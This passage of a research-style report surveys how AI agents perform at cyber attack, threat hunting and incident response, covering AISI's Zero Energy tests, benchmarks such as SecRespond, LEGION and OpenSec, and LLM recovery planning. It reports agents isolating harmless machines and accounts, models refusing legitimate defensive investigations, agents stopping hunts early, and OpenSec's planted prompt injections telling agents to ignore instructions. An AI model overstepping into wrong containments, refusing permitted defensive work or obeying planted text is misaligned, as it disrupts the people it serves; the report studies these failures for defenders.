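It is reasonable to assume the runs were independent if AISI fully restored the network between them. They would not be independent if one run left traces that helped the next, as happened with the agents that attempted the RAND challenges.

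Even if the twelve runs were perfectly independent, they would not show how the agent performs on other networks, because they all had the same target. If all twelve found the same weakness, they amount to one discovery repeated twelve times. A claim about hardened networks in general depends on the number of networks tested, which here is one. With one success in one trial, the same formula gives a lower limit of 2.5%, which is close to useless, and even that assumes AISI picked the network at random from the ones we care about. To support a lower limit of 74% for networks in general, an agent would have to succeed on all of twelve different, randomly chosen networks.

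The contrast with Sol is more robust because all three models faced the same network and the same configuration error. If Sol also had twelve attempts, its zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of at most 26%, well below the lower limits for both Astra models. We can be fairly confident that the newer models were better at this task, but not about the reason.

### The NCSC's reading

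Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

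Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. He bases this on both the Zero Energy result and the NCSC's knowledge of how companies actually protect themselves, since the result alone wouldn't support it. The simulated network may well have been more secure than many real ones, in which case success against it makes success against some of them plausible. The size of that share is unknown. Haigh also expects such attacks to be detectable, but this helps only if defenders react in time.

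Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, remove unnecessary internet access, and fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours. He also recommends taking old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them, and practising isolating and restoring machines. None of this advice is new, as he acknowledges, and most of it would also help against a human attacker.

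He forecasts that open-weight models will probably reach a level comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's finding that they lag four to six months behind the best closed models. Some of the evidence for that lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, attempted with 2.5 million tokens each time, on which AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was strongest on well-scoped tasks, so the lag could be longer on open-ended attacks. Testing open-weight models on Zero Energy itself would be more informative.

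In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test models starting from both outside and inside it. If the same model does much worse from outside, the configuration error greatly affected the first results.

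## Investigating intrusions that no alert has pointed to

The NCSC expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable. Researchers have tested whether agents could detect them in two kinds of test. In the first, the agent gets an alert or a question, such as which account opened the customer records at three in the morning, and has to find the answer. In the second, it gets a large set of logs and has to find an intrusion that nobody has described. The best models now answer over 90% of the questions in one public test of the first kind, but in an April 2026 test of the second kind, the best model found about 4% of the malicious events.

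### One hunt through raw event logs

Suppose the log server at the thirty-person firm holds 100,000 records from the past month, and nobody has reported anything odd. Each record gives a time, a machine, an account and an event, such as a login or a program starting.

The hunter has to begin with a guess about what an intruder would do. Intruders who control one machine often use its stored passwords to log in to others, so a sensible first step is to list every account that used a machine for the first time in the past week:

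```
SELECT account, machine, MIN(time) AS first_login
FROM logins
GROUP BY account, machine
HAVING first_login >= '2026-11-23'
```

The query returns 40 pairs of accounts and machines. Nearly all have ordinary explanations, such as a new employee or a replacement laptop. One is harder to explain because the accounts clerk's account logged in to the directory server at 3:02 a.m. The hunter checks earlier records from the clerk's laptop and sees that an unfamiliar program started just after the clerk opened an email attachment. In later records, the hunter finds a new scheduled task on the file server that runs the same program every morning.

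The scheduled task runs under a second account, and the hunter hasn't checked where else that account has logged in. It would be easy to stop before doing so, because the evidence so far explains how the intruder got in, moved to other machines and planned to stay. The hunter can't confirm from the logs that the hunt is complete.

### How much an alert gives away

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 records come from the attack, and an agent recognises 90% of the malicious records and mistakes only 1% of the ordinary ones for malicious. If it searches everything, it will flag 90 malicious records and 999 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its flags will be correct. Now suppose an alert identifies the clerk's laptop and the time, which narrows the search to 300 records, 60 of them malicious. With the same error rates and no more familiarity with the attack, the agent will flag 54 malicious records and two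 or three ordinary ones, so about 96% of its flags will be correct.

Questions narrow the search in a similar way. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* from the logs of a controlled Microsoft cloud network, arranged in 57 tables. They graphed how the evidence in each incident connects, then had language models write 7,542 questions from pairs of points on the graphs, with one point as the background and the other as the answer. An agent may have to follow several steps from one to the other, but it knows that a connection exists and that the evidence is somewhere in the tables.

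CFA-bench is a set of 20 forensic tasks about vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, so the agent is looking for something that already has a name. GPT-4o scored 23.5%, the best result listed in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), but it is now a very old model and its score shows little about current agents.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tried to make questions less revealing. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts, and 135 alerts that the agent must sort into real and false. One original question asked which address was responsible for a port scan (probing a machine to see which services answer), which reveals that a scan took place. The new version first asks whether there is any evidence of port scanning. That is fairer, but it still tells the agent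 to look for port scanning, an idea that someone hunting without an alert would have to come up with themselves. Of the 11 models tested, recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on the more complex tasks.

Newer models do very well when they have questions to guide them. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public competition in which contestants investigate two incidents with the log-search product Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The agents had a lot of help, since 23 of the questions came with findings from earlier ones, and an agent that answered wrongly got a hint but lost some of the points. The competition data has been public since 2017, and some models could answer a substantial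 number of the questions without looking at the logs, so part of their score may come from memory.

Question-based tests also leave out much of an analyst's job. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises a multiple-choice benchmark from Meta because it doesn't require a model to find log sources, and notes that real analysts must decide when to stop, escalate or try another approach. SentinelOne sells security products, but the criticism is reasonable.

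### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent no questions to answer. A program combines recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection into longer campaigns. It also shifts the times and disguises the names of machines and accounts, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording it saw in training. In each hunt, the agent searches a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records with queries like the one above and submits the exact time of every event it considers malicious.

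According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agents also received a threat briefing and could make 50 queries per hunt. They therefore had good reason to believe there was an attack to find, while hunters at real firms often lack such a reason.

To pass, an agent must find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for letting it work unsupervised in a security operations centre. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or staying there, as defined in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers tested five models on 26 attack campaigns: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did best, finding 3.8% of malicious events on average and at least half in 5 of 13 tactics. The other four models did not find half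 in any tactic, and no run found every event.

A few days later, the company behind the benchmark publicised results for 11 models, with slightly different figures. Black Hat MEA gives these for three of them:

| Model | Malicious events found | Coverage score | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | – | $0.19 |

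According to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, the larger group included Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer Opus model did no better than its predecessor.

An agent can score 46% on coverage while finding only 4% of the events. The company describes coverage as the average share of attack evidence found per tactic, so a tactic with few events counts as much as one with many. Suppose one tactic has 10 events and the agent finds 9, while another has 990 and the agent finds 20. The agent's average across the two tactics is 46%, but it has found only 2.9% of all the events. If the real campaigns are similarly uneven, Opus 4.6 may have seen much more of the attack's overall pattern than the 4% figure suggests.

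The company, Simbian, sells AI agents for security operations, and Kumar is its founder and chief executive. Its product includes a sophisticated scaffold, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models fail at defence without one. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Simbian also claims in a press release that its own system is 95% accurate in customers' networks, but that figure doesn't refer to this benchmark, so we can't compare it with the models' scores.

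### Stopping before the hunt is over

Some of the models stopped making progress before they had used all 50 queries because they treated the investigation as finished. Ending an investigation at the first plausible explanation, without checking for anything else, is called premature closure. It is a much smaller danger in a CTF, where the task is finished only when the agent has the flag.

A rough calculation shows how long a careful hunter should continue. Suppose the hunter has found one foothold and thinks there is a 50% chance of a second. If there is a second, each new search has a 20% chance of revealing it. After five searches that find nothing, the chance that a second foothold exists is

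0.5 × 0.8⁵ / (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 25%

This falls below 5% only after 14 searches that find nothing. An agent that finds the first foothold after 20 queries would have enough queries left to run all 14, but it has to decide to continue without any sign that there is more to find.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem even when an alert started the investigation. The researchers, who work at Legion Security, built a simulator that generates a company's logs and inserted attacks based on 74 scenarios. The alert usually names little more than one person or machine. When attacks unfolded slowly, the agents noticed the first suspicious event but often failed to trace later events in other kinds of log. In one scenario, an invoice fraud carried out over weeks through emails that look legitimate, agents uncovered only 37–76% of the events, depending on the agent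 design.

### Alerted and silent traces on a compromised machine

The scheduled task in the hunt at the invented firm was a trace of an intrusion that raised no alarm. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find such traces when an alert has exposed only part of an intrusion. The team, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set up ten cloud servers and broke into each one. The agent receives a copy of the server's disk, alerts from a security product, and scan results for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It has to report what happened and propose repairs. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions trigger alerts, and the rest leave only altered files and settings.

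Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, and three language models graded the agents' reports against them. A human expert graded a sample without seeing the models' scores and came within one point of them 98% of the time, so the grading seems reliable.

None of the 23 models completely solved any of the ten cases. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for its repair plans. However, that average leaves out one case the model refused to work on, which concerned a self-spreading malicious software package. If we count the refusal as zero, because a defender would have received no report, the model's scores drop to about 71% and 59%, and it falls from first place to seventh.

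Malicious files, processes and network addresses often trigger alerts. Persistence mechanisms, which are changes that let an attacker keep access after a restart or a clean-up, trigger them less often. Comparing these two kinds of finding gives a rough idea of how alerts affect detection.

| Detection score | Malicious files, processes and addresses | Persistence mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional disk scanner | 43.6% | 2.1% |
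| Average of 23 models | 75.4% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.4% | 67.8% |

The models scored about 17 points lower on persistence on average. This gap only roughly measures the difference between traces that triggered alerts and traces that didn't, because some of the persistence mechanisms also appeared in alerts. But Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they read individual cases, where agents followed the trail from the alerts and rarely searched the whole disk on their own initiative. The agents were still far better than the conventional scanner at finding persistence, so they can do more than repeat what is in the alerts.

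The models' detection scores averaged about 85% when the intruder had used a famous flaw in the logging software Log4j, but only 58% when the intruder had guessed a Windows password and then abused a badly configured service. Wang and colleagues say that Log4j was the easiest case because the models already knew the flaw. This fits the claim that agents do better on familiar problems, but the Log4j attack may also have been easier to detect because it had a single entry point and a simple sequence of steps. Ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

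In another experiment, the team gave agents a written procedure based on how experienced responders investigate and repair machines. With it, Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. The procedure contained no facts about the ten cases, so the model's earlier failures probably happened largely because it didn't look in the right places.

The procedure didn't always help. With it, GLM-5.1's detection score dropped by 12 points on one case and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model stopped investigating after working through the kinds of trace the procedure listed. If so, the procedure itself caused the model to stop too early.

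### Rival explanations for the low scores

Agents failed on the Cyber Defense Benchmark even though the attacks in it were probably familiar to the models. The recordings came from a public collection of known techniques, and Chona and colleagues derived the correct answers from Sigma rules, a widely used format for describing suspicious log entries. The models may well have seen many such rules in training. The task was unusual because the agents had to find traces of these attacks without being told where to look.

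The benchmarks also differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of any one:

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk questions | A question, often with earlier findings | A correct answer | 93.9% for the best model |
| LEGION | An alert | An attack event appears during the investigation | 89–97% |
| SecRespond | A disk and alerts | A judged finding in a report | 79.0% for the best model |
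| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A briefing and raw logs | The exact time of a malicious event | 3.8% for the best model |

Scoring alone might explain much of the gap between the LEGION and Cyber Defense Benchmark results. LEGION's event score includes anything the agent uncovered during the investigation, even if the agent left it out of the report. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, an event counts only if the agent submits it. An analyst who found an attack that left 1,000 log entries and submitted the ten most important would score 1%, although those ten might be all the firm needed. Testing skilled people on the same campaigns would show how demanding the scoring is.

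The amount of data is a less convincing explanation. One of LEGION's simulated companies has 600,000 events, over four times as many as the largest database in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. GPT-5.5, running in a simple scaffold, uncovered 91% of the attack events there. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events per employee, the figure fell only to 89%, and tripling the harmless activity that looks suspicious lowered it to 90%. But these investigations started from an alert, which lets an agent ignore most of the data. The amount of ordinary activity matters much more when nothing narrows the search, as the example with 100,000 records shows.

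The evidence on whether larger budgets help is mixed. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit on the Splunk questions from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On a set of CTF challenges, raising the same model's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 had increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. The difference fits AISI's suggestion that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, a higher query limit might have helped the models that used all 50 queries, but it wouldn't have helped those that stopped early unless something had made them continue.

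The scaffold and the guidance it contains probably matter more. Simbian ran the models in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with no procedure for hunting. In an earlier Simbian test of SOC work, models scored 61–67% with a clear structure and "broke down" without it, according to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark* (2025). *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also found that a standard workflow worked better than open-ended reasoning. These results and the gains from SecRespond's written procedure are fairly good evidence that agents can often recognize an attack but search for it badly.

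More elaborate scaffolds don't necessarily solve this. LEGION compared five designs, including one in which a coordinator assigns work to six specialists and another in which a critic looks for gaps in the first draft. In all five, between 28% and 39% of the addresses, domains and other indicators reported as part of the attack were wrong. Such mistakes are especially harmful if an agent can act on them, for example by disabling an innocent employee's account.

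Agents may also lack context that a firm's own staff would have. An analyst might know that an administrator always tests backups on Sundays, even if no log records the arrangement. Such context matters in the LEGION scenarios where employees steal data with their own accounts, because each action is legitimate and only the overall pattern is suspicious. When a departing employee downloaded a large number of files, agents uncovered 50–66% of the events. Missing context can't fully explain the events they missed, since LEGION's logs include each employee's normal activity, which an agent could have compared with the downloads.

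A better experiment would run one model on the same logs twice, once with an alert and once without, and score both runs the same way. The difference in scores would show how much the model depends on the alert. Repeating both runs with a type of attack that appeared after the model's training would show whether unfamiliar attacks widen that difference.

There appear to be no published results on the Cyber Defense Benchmark for models released since mid-2026, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra finds intrusions better than earlier models do. The closest evidence comes from LEGION, where two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, investigated attacks after an alert. In the simplest scaffold, Terra uncovered 83% of attack events, and 75% of the indicators it reported were correct. Luna uncovered 88%, but only 52% of its indicators were correct. GPT-5.5 uncovered 92%, with 64% correct. The GPT-5.6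 models ran each scenario only once, so small differences mean little, but neither model shows a gain over GPT-5.5 comparable to Astra's gain over Sol on attack tasks.

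## Deciding when to contain an attack and how to recover

An agent that has found signs of an intrusion still has to decide what to do about them. At the thirty-person firm, the accounts clerk's account logged in to the directory server at 3:02 a.m., and an unfamiliar program now runs every morning on the file server. Cutting off the wrong machine would stop people working, but waiting would give an intruder more time. In tests, agents often contain the wrong things even in common kinds of incidents. Several new planning methods are meant to make these decisions more reliable, but researchers have mostly tested them on attacks similar to those in the training data.

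### From evidence to action and back

A responder works in a loop of forming a hypothesis from evidence, acting on it, and checking the result. The login and a suspicious email attachment suggest that an intruder has the clerk's password, so the agent disables the clerk's account. If the hypothesis is right, the strange logins should stop. If a different account logs in to the directory server an hour later, the agent has to revise its hypothesis and look for other stolen passwords.

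An unfamiliar incident can break this loop at any step. The logs may not record the evidence that matters. The agent may mistake the attack for a similar one it knows and respond to that instead. For example, it may assume the intruder stole a password and change it, when the intruder stole a login session that may survive the change. If the logs then show no activity, the intruder may have left or may be doing something the logs don't record. The agent can only revise its hypothesis if it made a prediction specific enough to turn out wrong.

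A team of agents may fail to contain the right machine even when one of them correctly identifies it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team whose analyst agent traced an intrusion to one of two gateway machines, but the lead agent had already contained the other. When the analyst pointed this out, the lead replied that it could not authorise a change of target.

Sometimes a model refuses to help form a hypothesis. Leading models refused to help responders reconstruct the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

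### How sure an agent should be

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an intruder controls a machine, L the loss that containing it would then prevent, and C the cost of containing it if it is innocent. Containment is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is $50,000. If isolating the clerk's laptop for a morning costs $500, the agent should do it even if p is only 1%. Isolating the directory server would stop everyone from logging in. If that costs $20,000, the agent should do it only if p is at least 29%. Here, an agent is calibrated if it acts once the evidence raises p to this threshold, and not before.

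In an unfamiliar incident, the agent may misjudge all three quantities. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents justify each decision to contain an attack by citing log records, weighing data security against disruption to the business, and predicting what will happen if they do nothing. These justifications would at least let a person see which estimate was wrong.

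### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) introduced a simulator that tests whether agents contain the right things. The defending agent has 15 steps. It can investigate by searching logs and opening emails and alerts, and it can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking an internet domain or resetting a user's account. Another LLM plays an attacker who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. Fixed rules limit the attacker's choices at each stage.

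Some of the evidence is misleading. Every scenario contains prompt injections, text that the attacker plants to influence any agent that reads it. Crude injections tell the agent to ignore its instructions, while more realistic ones imitate security advisories or log entries.

OpenSec has four main measures besides how often an agent acts:

- Time to first containment is the number of steps before the agent first contains something.
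- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containments that the agent made after retrieving trusted evidence about the target.
- Blast radius is the number of wrong containments for each correct one, including accounts and domains as well as machines.
- The injection violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent used something, such as a domain name, that appeared only in planted text.

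An accompanying post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), gives results for eight models over 40 episodes each. The last column covers only the realistic injections, which were the most effective kind.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | First containment (step) | Evidence-gated actions | Blast radius | Injection violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
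| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 72.2% | 0.39 | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 62.6% | 0.79 | 45% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 0.42 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 0.44 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 0.44 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 0.45 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 4.3 | 35.2% | 0.21 | 15% |
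| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 26.7% | 0.69 | 25% |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but every model also took containment action against something harmless in at least 45% of episodes. Every episode included a real attack, so these rates aren't false-positive rates in the usual sense, and they don't show how often the agents would disrupt a network where nothing was wrong.

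Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most restrained, partly because they often did nothing. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. Among episodes in which the model acted, Sonnet 4.5 made a mistake in 72% and Kimi K2.5 in 86%. GPT-5.2 Codex acted early and had the lowest rate, 62%, so waiting longer did not reliably lead to better choices.

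Looking at more evidence did not prevent mistakes either. The two models that most often checked for evidence also made mistakes in the most episodes. The measure of how often they checked records whether the agent had read trusted evidence about a machine, but not whether that evidence justified isolating the machine.

The injection results are also hard to interpret. Searching the logs for a planted domain to check whether it is dangerous would count as a violation, because the agent has used the planted text. The published rates don't separate this sensible behaviour from blocking the domain outright.

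The individual figures are uncertain because Barnes's paper and the post disagree. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 made a wrong containment in 97% of episodes and Sonnet 4.5 in 72%, both much higher than in the post. It also gives DeepSeek an overall injection violation rate of 78%, which the post's rates for the separate kinds of injection cannot add up to. In both sources, Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in the fewest episodes of the paper's four models, so that comparison is somewhat more reliable. According to the project's leaderboard page, OpenSec (2026), the models could write at most 600 tokens at a time, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used no extended reasoning. Those two might have done better with it.

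The post suggests that the models act on what usually happens in an attack instead of on the evidence in the logs. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly isolated the machine that an attacker would typically move to next, and blocked harmless billing and personnel websites. The post also notes that all eight models began with nearly the same three steps, but this is weaker evidence because OpenSec provides only three investigation tools.

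Unfamiliarity probably isn't the main cause of these mistakes, since phishing followed by data theft is one of the best-known attack patterns. An agent that relies on the usual pattern would presumably do worse when an attack differs from it, but OpenSec doesn't test this.

### Containing every attack and still causing harm

An agent could contain every attack on the thirty-person firm's computers by isolating all 34 machines at the first alert, but this would shut the firm down. OpenSec's containment score would hardly penalise it. The agent earns one point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, but can lose at most one point for each type of action. Isolating one compromised machine and 33 clean ones therefore earns the same containment points as isolating one compromised machine and two clean ones, although the overall score also deducts a tenth of a point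 for every step.

The score doesn't directly penalize missing an attack, so an agent has little reason to be selective once it has reached the cap. In the paper, GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the four models and contained 97% of the correct targets, but it made a mistake in nearly every episode. Barnes therefore advises against relying on the overall score when deciding whether to deploy an agent.

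Automatic containment may also miss attacks that a person would have caught. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated three policies for responding to 73 attack cases. Under one, a person reviewed every alert, and the defenders contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes. Under another, a model isolated anything it called malicious with at least 80% confidence and closed anything it called benign. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the model closed some real attacks as benign, and the defenders contained only 17.

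Two of the 16 automatic actions a day were wrong. In one case, the model isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Under the third policy, which required 95% confidence, 1.3 of 14 daily actions were wrong, so the model was at least 95% confident in about two thirds of its mistakes. The study concludes that automation suits a small set of actions that do little damage if wrong, which fits the threshold above.

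### Planning a recovery by looking ahead

Agents also have to repair what the intruder has done, and they struggled to complete these repairs in the SecRespond tests. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) divides recovery into six stages: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. The paper's method recommends one action at a time to a human operator until its model predicts that all six stages are complete.

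The first part of the method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task. The researchers ran attacks on 64 emulated machines and used the logs to write 500 examples, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then expanded to 68,000. After training on these, a small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, produced the reference action 89% of the time, up from 16%. It was already good at choosing the right type of action before training, so the researchers attribute the gain mainly to learning the style of the reference answers.

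In the next step, retrieval, the software takes machine names and vulnerability identifiers from the logs, looks them up in a threat-intelligence database and adds what it finds to the prompt. This step is meant for incidents newer than the model's training data. For example, a model trained before the Log4j flaw was discovered might only suggest isolating the affected machine, but with retrieved information it could recommend specific fixes. Retrieval can't help with a zero-day that nobody has written about.

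The last part is lookahead planning. The model proposes three actions and simulates three complete recoveries after each, alternately predicting the next state and choosing the next action. It then recommends the action with the shortest average recovery. At the firm, if the simulated recoveries averaged five steps after isolating the file server and seven after resetting the clerk's password, it would recommend isolating the server. But because the same model proposes the actions and predicts their results, if it misinterprets the attack, both may be wrong in the same way.

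Removing fine-tuning raised the average recovery time from 13.5 to 25.7 units. Removing lookahead raised it to 20.9, and removing retrieval raised it to 14.7. The method depends heavily on fine-tuning, the part most closely tied to past incidents.

### The bound on hallucinated actions

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged, as patching a program the firm doesn't use would. Their guarantee has two parts. The first concerns cases in which at least one proposed action is useful. Lookahead will then choose a useful action if

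δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount of recovery time that any useful action saves. The longest true and predicted recovery times are ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖, and both must be finite. The error η is the largest total difference between the model's predicted probabilities for the next state and the true ones, across all states and actions. The result also assumes enough imagined recoveries to make their average accurate.

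Suppose the longest recovery takes six actions, the model predicts this correctly, and every useful action shortens the recovery by one action. Then η must be below 1/(2 × 6 × 7), or about 0.012, so the model's probabilities can be off by only about one percentage point in total, even for the action it understands least. This is very demanding, especially in an unfamiliar incident, where large errors are most likely. The method may still choose well when the condition isn't met, but this isn't guaranteed.

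The second part estimates how often every proposed action is hallucinated. The researchers check L sample actions by hand, find that a share ĥ of them are hallucinated, and limit how far the true rate h is likely to exceed this:

P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 sample actions are hallucinated and ε is 0.15. The chance that this estimate is 15 or more percentage points below the true rate, h, is at most about 1%, so we can be about 99% confident that h is under 45%. If it is, the chance that three proposed actions are all hallucinated is at most 0.45³, or about 9%, and for ten actions it is at most about 0.03%. This is why the researchers say that longer planning can make the probability as small as one likes.

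The calculation assumes that hallucinations are independent and equally likely in every incident. Suppose instead that 90% of incidents are familiar and the model hallucinates 20% of its actions in them, but it hallucinates every action in the unfamiliar 10%. Its overall rate is 28%, and the formula gives a chance of about three in a million that ten proposals are all useless. The real chance is about 10%, because all ten are useless in every unfamiliar incident. Extra planning removes the failures in familiar incidents but not those in unfamiliar ones.

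The definition also leaves out actions that make matters worse, such as isolating an innocent server. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, include these and let the method abstain. It predicts the remaining recovery time Tᵢ after each of N proposed actions and measures how well the predictions agree:

λ = exp(−(β/N) Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

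T̄ is the average prediction and β controls how heavily the method penalizes disagreement among the predictions. With the researchers' settings, the method acts only if λ is above 0.9. It acts on predictions of 5, 5 and 5, which give a λ of 1, but predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give 0.82, so it asks an expert or a test system for feedback. In the researchers' tests, abstaining reduced the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%.

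The researchers used 100 examples of hallucinated actions to choose a threshold that would let through at most 5% of similar cases. Their proof explicitly assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those examples, so the 5% limit is not guaranteed for an incident unlike them. A model that makes the same wrong prediction three times will also look consistent.

### Recovery times on published logs

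The NDSS paper tested its method on logs from 25 incidents in four public collections. Each action counted as one unit, or two if it included unnecessary steps.

| Source of logs | NDSS method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
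| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |

The reported advantage of "up to 22%" matches the comparison with o3. The method's recoveries were 17% shorter than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best alternative on average. Both figures are based on the number of actions, not the time they took, so isolating a machine in seconds counts the same as copying its disk for two hours.

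The method was within about 1% of the best rival on the first two collections, 7% ahead on the third and 26% ahead on the fourth. Hammar helped create the fourth collection, and its attacks include three software flaws that the team also used to produce training examples. The method therefore had its largest lead on incidents that closely resembled its training data, but with only 25 incidents, we can't be sure that the resemblance was the reason.

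The public collections contained attack logs but no response plans, so Hammar and colleagues wrote the reference plans themselves. Another expert might reasonably have recovered the same systems differently. The researchers still consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions.

### Revising the account of the attack

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) added a way to revise the hypothesis about the attack during the response. The agent guesses the attacker's tactics, predicts the next alerts, plans by lookahead and acts. It then compares the predicted alerts with the real ones. If they differ substantially, GPT-5.2 suggests another explanation and the agent plans again. For example, if the agent expects ransomware to encrypt the firm's files but sees large outgoing transfers, it should consider data theft.

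This agent recovered up to 23% faster than frontier models, with speed again measured by the number of actions. Revision contributed little to this speedup, and removing fine-tuning or lookahead hurt performance much more. Gao and colleagues suspect that the plans, typically five actions long, were too short for revision to matter. The agent also took about 20 minutes to produce a plan, which could be too slow against ransomware.

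The agent's ability to revise its hypothesis is limited in ways that would matter more in an unfamiliar incident. GPT-5.2 must choose from a fixed list of candidate tactics, so it can't propose a tactic that isn't on the list. The agent also needs accurate predictions to detect when its hypothesis is wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its alert predictions scored 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns but only 0.57 for normal activity. A surprising alert may mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or it may just be a false alarm.

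Published logs are a poor test of this kind of agent because they don't change in response to its actions. If the agent isolates the clerk's laptop, the next alerts in the log are still those recorded while the laptop was connected. GPT-5.2 also judged which actions were unnecessary when scoring the results, so it may have missed the same mistakes in both roles.

### Replaying the attack in a copy of the network

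*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) replaces the recorded logs with a digital twin, a working copy of the network with about 33 components. The agent replays its account of the attack in the twin and checks whether the same machines are affected and the same alerts appear. If not, it revises the account once. It then tries out its recovery commands in the twin and chooses among them.

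In the simplest of three attack scenarios, this revision raised the average share of attack steps the agent identified from 50% to 60%. In the next, the share rose from 76% to 87%, mostly because the agent became much better at recognising one step it had usually missed. In the third, it had already identified every step before the revision.

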